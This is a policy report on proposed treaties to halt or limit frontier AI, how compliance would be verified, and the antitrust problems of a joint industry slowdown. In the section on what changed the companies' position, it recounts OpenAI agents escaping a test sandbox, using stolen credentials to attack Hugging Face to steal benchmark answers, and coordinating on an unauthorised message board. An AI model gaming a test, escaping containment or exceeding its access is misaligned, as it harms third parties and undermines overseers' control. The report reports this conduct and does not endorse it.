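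## From late 2025: Agreements to halt or limit development, and how compliance would be checked

If the United States and China wanted to stop racing each other to develop AI, they would have to agree on what to stop and how each could check that the other had stopped. Since late 2025 researchers have proposed detailed terms, including a full draft treaty, but no government has adopted any of them. Intelligence agencies already have some of the tools for checking, such as satellites and informants, but no international body uses them to police AI training.

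### From a compute cap to a call for prohibition

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, which would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. They included Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama.

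A poll conducted alongside the letter found that 64 percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported unregulated development (Fortune, 2025). People might answer differently if the question named a particular treaty and its drawbacks.

The Statement left open who would enforce the prohibition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", as the blogger thezvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

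### MIRI's draft treaty

A workable version appeared the next month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The paper also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

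The United States and China would have to stop together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's figure of a 93-day lag suggests it would now take less time. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits as technology changed. The technical body's head could change a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

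Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ FLOP to improve a finished model. MIRI's *Summary* notes that about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the ban would begin well below the frontier. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for specialised models, such as medical systems.

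The treaty would also require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. These chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the useful speed assumed earlier. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms can also make AI more capable. Governments would therefore ban or supervise research into stronger general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training one model across many sites. Research on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

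A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection at short notice. The council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project stopped. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect under MAIM, but with agreed rules. The council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. Because the council would work by consensus, it probably could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent.

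MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had jointly tested ways to check compliance.

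Scher and colleagues concede that the full agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse some of the powers it created. The financial cost has probably grown since they wrote, as the size of Anthropic's spending commitments suggests.

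Three other proposals from 2025 set different limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the figures in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Training ban above | Ban on clusters faster than |
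|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100s |

The highest training limits are a thousand times the lowest, which shows how little anyone knows about the level at which training becomes dangerous. A limit on computing speed adds some protection because it gives others time to notice a violation. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with about four months at 10²⁰ FLOP a second.

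### Keeping track of the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking compliance into three problems. Inspectors must bring every new chip into the monitoring system, find older chips outside it, and make sure the chips inside it do nothing prohibited.

New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them or their parts. For example, only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory. An inspector could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain practical for years.

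Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Analysts can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s by satellite if nobody is hiding it, because it draws about 10 megawatts and usually has conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. If a government were actively concealing a project, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their lower figure rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, 10,000 chips is more than 600 times MIRI's limit of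 16. For sites too small for satellites to find, the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and owners who obeyed the law.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm how they are being used. Operators might be using a data centre to answer customers' questions, which the treaty would allow, or to train a prohibited model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. The chip-level controls described earlier could eventually replace some of these inspections.

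If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could have it switched off. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem technically solvable. But they leave out commercial costs and disputes over sovereignty, and a treaty that often relied on switching off data centres would lose much of its support. They also do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which may be the hardest political question.

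### Watching research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines the part of the MIRI draft that is hardest to check. A new algorithm may begin as a few lines of code. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier usually need much more computing power.

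Scher lists 28 ways to check for or discourage banned research. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

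Known developers would face more routine checks. An AI system could read all their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything and that nobody had manipulated it. Full-time auditors could also work inside each company, much as federal inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

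Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. If a model used an undisclosed algorithm that was much better than the known ones, it would probably mean someone had done banned research. These inspections would make it harder to use a secret laboratory's discoveries in the largest data centres, though they would not reveal the laboratory directly.

Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, which may be few enough to watch. Criminal penalties would persuade many of them to do something else. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

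Secret data centres remain the largest gap in verification, and using AI systems as researchers makes it worse. A hidden project with 500 human scientists has 500 potential informants, while one in which AI does most of the work might need only a few people. On the other hand, inspectors can monitor an AI system constantly without the privacy objections that monitoring people would raise.

Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research. They warned that after that point a treaty would have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI has come much closer to that point since November 2025. Governments signing a treaty now would therefore probably need to monitor what people ask the strongest models to do. They could impose this monitoring on large data centres, but not on open-weight models that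 people have already downloaded.

### Why the limits weaken with time

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits, as they do any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and developers could train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned without needing permission. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years, and fewer if chips also got faster.

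The technical body could keep lowering its limits, but it would have to inspect more and more people. Eventually the limits would cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments should not monitor even if they could. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the system would fail first at finding hidden chips.

Restrictions on research are meant to slow this process. If they cut research effort to 10 percent of its former level, and algorithms improved in proportion to effort, the four years would become about 42. Real progress would not follow effort so closely. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven on its own, and another such discovery could come without warning. The long-term survival of an AI treaty would therefore depend on research restrictions, the rules that inspectors would find hardest to check.

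### A slowdown, or a treaty that waits

Some researchers would rather slow development than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors. They recommend a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move gradually towards superintelligence. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. The companies' own plan for pacing, which soon followed, would require less of governments.

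Such openness would make it harder to hide a dangerous project, but it would also spread better training methods. The MIRI draft would keep many of those methods secret because they reduce the compute needed to build dangerous AI. The choice depends partly on the goal, since openness suits a slowdown in which every participant expects to keep building, and secrecy suits a halt that has to last for decades.

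Another option is a conditional treaty, whose strictest rules take effect only when a warning sign appears. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed one in 2025. Safety institutes would audit developers above a compute threshold and could pause their work if the audits found the risk unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to sign than an immediate halt. Those that doubt the danger would expect never to face a pause, and their companies could keep developing AI in the meantime.

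Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to act until a model shows a dangerous ability. Researchers cannot reliably predict when that will happen, so the sign might come too late. By then the model would already exist, more chips would have spread, and some governments might have built secret facilities. Tests are also an uncertain trigger, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The country with the leading model would have the most to lose from a result showing danger, and could dispute it.

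A conditional treaty would work only if governments set up the checks long before they needed them. If the danger sign appeared in 2028 and nobody had a register of chips, governments would spend the first years of the pause searching for them. Governments that disagree about whether to halt now could still agree to start the register, which is also one of the first steps MIRI proposes.

### When a limit should end

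Most supporters of a halt want to lift it eventually, but they disagree about what should happen first. Some want the alignment problem solved. Others also want governments to prepare for mass unemployment or prevent a few people from gaining too much power. If the members of an agreement never settled what the limit was for, they would be unlikely to agree that it had served its purpose.

Earlier treaties offer little help in deciding when an agreement's goal is complete. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified this. Their terms on ending mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. The United States, for example, withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles.

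Finke compares several conditions for raising a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have shrunk by then, and developers could spend the years before it preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that raising the limit was safe, because it would mostly reflect the safety of the models that the treaty still allowed. Progress in safety research would be a better measure of the danger, but governments would have to define that progress precisely enough to recognise it.

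One of Finke's examples shows how hard that is. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the treaty's limits would have been relaxed too early.

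Finke recommends that members create an organisation to propose the conditions while the limits are in force. Members would have five years to accept its proposals. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long.

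The agreement in the MIRI draft would last much longer. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have succeeded for years and experts agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

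The two plans differ most in what happens if the members cannot agree. Under Finke's plan, the limits would expire, so a country that expected to win a race could refuse to extend them. Under MIRI's plan, the limits would stay in place, and either the United States or China could block a change that most scientists thought was safe. Both plans leave the decision to governments, without providing a way to measure the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demanded.

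### The dispute over a ban

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a ban to a wider audience in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that no country gains from building something it cannot control, and that governments can still monitor the few companies that make advanced chips. Many of the readers who commented were hostile. Miotti repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

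Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits, including vaccines against engineered viruses and self-driving cars that could prevent most road deaths. The car example is weak against the MIRI draft, which specifically allows self-driving cars. The objection is stronger for medicine, where a general-purpose model might make discoveries that a specialised one would miss. If a halt lasted decades, people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Supporters accept these deaths because they think the alternative carries a serious risk of killing everyone. Someone who put that risk at one in a million would reasonably reject a halt.

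Kaplan does put it very low, arguing that computers have only the goals people give them. Kaplan notes that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they were trying to complete a test and then reported their results. But they attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do. An AI with no goals of its own can still cause harm if it pursues an assigned goal by means its owner never considered.

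Kaplan also objects that nobody can say where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins, so governments would have to stop all advanced research. The draft treaties avoid this problem by limiting compute. That gives inspectors a clear number, but Kaplan is right that it would also stop many harmless projects. Kaplan adds that a large data centre might be streaming films or processing shopping orders. This is a good argument against relying on satellite pictures alone, though inspectors inside the building could check what it is used for.

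Critics also fear that a ban would create a dangerous authority. One reader of Persuasion observed that preventing anyone from holding ultimate power seems to require another ultimate power to decide who has broken the rules. Scher warns that governments could use the compliance checks to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries as safeguards, and argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That argument assumes that superintelligence is coming and that somebody will be able to control it, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

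Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a ban futile and potentially dangerous. A ban would be dangerous if the most careful developers obeyed it and others cheated. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a ban by arguing that a government that understood the threat would want to enforce it for its own survival, and notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. That example does little to support the argument, because North Korea did build the weapons despite international law, and with superintelligence the danger is in building it. The argument also requires every capable government to share this view of the risk, because one that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to build it.

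Supporters have most trouble disputing the objection that governments do not want a ban. Scher and colleagues say so themselves, and Miotti sees little appetite in Washington for international cooperation. MIRI hopes that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change this quickly. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds that states have recently agreed on treaties about cybercrime and the oceans despite their rivalries, though those treaties did not require any great power to stop its most valuable industry. Miotti prefers the precedent of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it, while a ban on superintelligence would place the greatest burden on the countries closest to building it.

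## June to December 2026: The companies' call to slow down together, and antitrust law

The leading developers want something milder than a ban. In the second half of 2026, several of their chief executives said publicly that their companies should slow AI progress together. No agreed limit is publicly known. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and OpenAI has paused some of its training, but each did so alone. The joint measures are still proposals, and American antitrust law may forbid the most important one.

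### What changed the companies' position

In June 2026 Anthropic published internal evidence that its models were taking over the work of AI research. The company gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

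Another experiment was closer to real research. Two people spent about a week studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

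Anthropic also deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. The comparison favors the models, because it includes only bad human decisions and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported some of the doubts about the company's conclusions.

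The following month OpenAI had a serious accident while testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a cybersecurity benchmark. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models broke out of a closed test environment and found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

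METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, where they worked out how to beat the test.

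According to Axios, Altman told interviewers that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In an essay that September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this forecast, and the incident is better evidence of misbehaviour than of that much capability.

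### From a petition to a three-step plan

On July 28, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The statement had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. By one count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was notably absent.

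Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising its potential to improve commutes. Thezvi replied that so many senior people were able to sign because the wording was vague. Both could be right, since a statement can show that its signers are worried without committing them to anything.

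The plan came on September 12, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He did not propose to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so safety researchers can study those problems directly. An extra year or two of that work, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

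1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They would check how models are trained as well as how finished models behave, report incidents, and verify that the company kept its safety promises.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would need government support for legal reasons.
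3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, as far as they could verify compliance.

Only the first of the three steps binds anyone. Anthropic promised to carry it out alone, but the promise is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the evaluators had since begun work. It also outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The White House has encouraged similar steps in a voluntary pledge. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company had said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, so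 its position seems to have narrowed.

### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A developer that slows down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply.

Once there is an agreement, the legal test depends on its type. Courts condemn some types automatically, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

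In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies these rules to the most detailed design for a joint pause, which comes from *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). Under this design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

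The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The risk is small if each decides separately whether to pause. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and rule it automatically illegal. Under a third option, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as written promises, inspections and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

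Even if the agreement escaped automatic condemnation, it might still be illegal under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. A defendant may argue that its agreement improves competition, but not that competition is too dangerous.

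AI companies that say racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They might reply that customers will not buy AI they cannot trust, so a limit makes the product possible. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted a related point, that college sports teams need some common rules to have a product at all. It applied the rule of reason to the teams' limits on televised games but still struck them down. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall on people who are not customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

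### Two examples

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree to **share incident reports**. If an agent escapes a test environment, its developer must tell the other two within three days which flaw the agent used and how staff stopped it. This is an agreement between competitors, but none of them has promised to sell less or delay a release, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The companies can easily explain the benefit in terms the law accepts, because each can fix the same flaw and sell a safer product.

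The reports could create an antitrust risk if they also contain commercially sensitive information. If one revealed that OpenAI had delayed a March release until June, for example, Anthropic might feel less pressure to release its own model quickly. The companies could reduce this risk by leaving out prices, customers and release dates, and by having an outside body remove anything sensitive. METR has proposed part of such a system. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

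A clear safe harbour would help. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to restore one they wrote for health care in 1996 and have since withdrawn, then extend it to data that is anonymous, aggregated or old. The 1996 rule, meant for surveys of prices and wages, required an independent organiser, data more than three months old, and at least five participants, none supplying more than a quarter of the data behind any figure.

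Those conditions would work badly for reports of AI incidents. There may not be five frontier developers to take part, and participants could easily guess whose model had escaped. Three months is also roughly how long the best open-weight model takes to catch up to where the frontier was. A useful safe harbour for incident reports would have to allow immediate sharing and limit what the reports contain instead.

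The second example is a **maximum rate of progress**. Suppose the same companies agree that none will let the effective compute of its best model grow more than threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Under the agreement, a tenfold gain would take about 25 months, so customers would wait about 13 months longer for it. Agreeing to hold back a better product is close to a classic limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, the harm to customers would be obvious, and the companies' main defence would be the one that failed for the engineers.

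Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses, so the penalties could be large. If 30 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and the delay made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less, they would lose $360 million, and the companies would owe $1.08 billion. Anthropic earned more than that in an average week in the third quarter of 2026, so damages of that size would not ruin it. But a court could also order the companies to end the agreement, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

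### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

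The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable replies of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as acceptance. Amodei wrote in the essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

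The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew their plan might be illegal, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. A challenge to such requests would be hard to win, because American law generally protects rivals' right to lobby the government together. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues on safety grounds that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

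To survive an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and welcoming a rival's essay on social media may not be enough. Lehane's statement is more useful to them, but work on shared safety tests would be quite different from a promise to slow down. The plaintiffs must also show harm, but the companies have continued to release better models since calling for a slowdown, which makes them look insincere but helps their defence in court.

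The complaint is the latest reported step in the case, and its claims are still allegations. Even an early ruling could matter a great deal. If the judge let the case proceed on public statements alone, executives would have good reason to stop discussing the pace of AI.

### The request for an exemption

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before the September essay. According to the Buist complaint, Congress had not enacted any exemption by September 18.

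President Trump then rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning building an advantage that keeps competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

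Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests do not contradict each other, because a company that wants binding rules for everyone may also want permission to cooperate in the meantime. The scope of that permission matters more than whether the requests are consistent. Law360 describes the companies as asking for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. A narrow waiver would easily cover incident reports and safety tests, but probably not a limit on progress.

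### Other ways to make cooperation legal

An exemption passed by Congress would protect a private agreement most completely, because it could block lawsuits by subscribers and states as well as federal agencies. Congress passed a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. But a badly written exemption could also protect ordinary collusion, and Congress might take years to correct it.

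A **business review letter** is quicker. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. This process would suit incident reports well. However, the department can later change its position, and a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, so it would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit. Informal approval from officials is weaker still, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that it does not make an illegal agreement legal.

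The agencies could also publish general guidance. A March 2026 article by Felstead in Lawfare proposed that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the FTC had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and several groups have since asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can help competition. But it said the agencies should check whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation, and a limit on the rate of progress would do both.

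The **National Cooperative Research and Production Act**, first passed in 1984, already gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in time owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose. Developers could use the Act's protection to build safety tests together or study how agents escape. It would not help them slow down together, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research.

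**Limits imposed by government** would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels the cleanest solution, but the least likely to come soon. Governments can already delay individual models under other powers. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions show that the US government can hold back a model, but they are a poor example of how to do it because they came with few published rules.

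| Remedy | Incident reports | Limit on progress | Private lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by Congress | Could cover them | Could cover it, if broad | Could block them | Proposed |
| Business review letter | Good fit | Approval unlikely | Still possible | Procedure exists |
| Cooperative research law | Good fit if part of joint research | Does not cover it | Still possible, usually for single damages | In force |
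| Limit set by government | Could require them | Could require it | No private agreement to challenge | Proposed as a general rule |

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to agree on a slower rollout. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate developers directly, arguing that they had already shown they would not put safety first.

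The Chamber published no names or vote counts with the quotations, so readers cannot tell how large the majority was. The experts also disagreed about the law. Some thought the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from collusion. One objected that agencies would then have to weigh safety against competition, which the Professional Engineers case arguably forbids. If that expert is right, guidance would protect incident reports but not a limit on progress.

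### European law

EU competition law would probably be no easier on a joint slowdown. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it lists agreements that limit "technical development" as an example. Companies can defend an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if they show that customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. To use this defence for a slowdown, they would have to show that limiting AI progress improves products or promotes technical progress, perhaps by making AI more reliable.

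In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. The AI case differs because developers would be limiting capability to make their products safer, while the carmakers held back a benefit to public health. Still, the Commission showed that it would punish rivals for agreeing to innovate less, even when they had not fixed prices. It also told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation were legal, and AI developers could ask for similar guidance.

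European developers have one advantage because the AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators. A regulator that received several similar reports could warn the whole industry without any agreement between rivals. However, the Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

### What the companies have done

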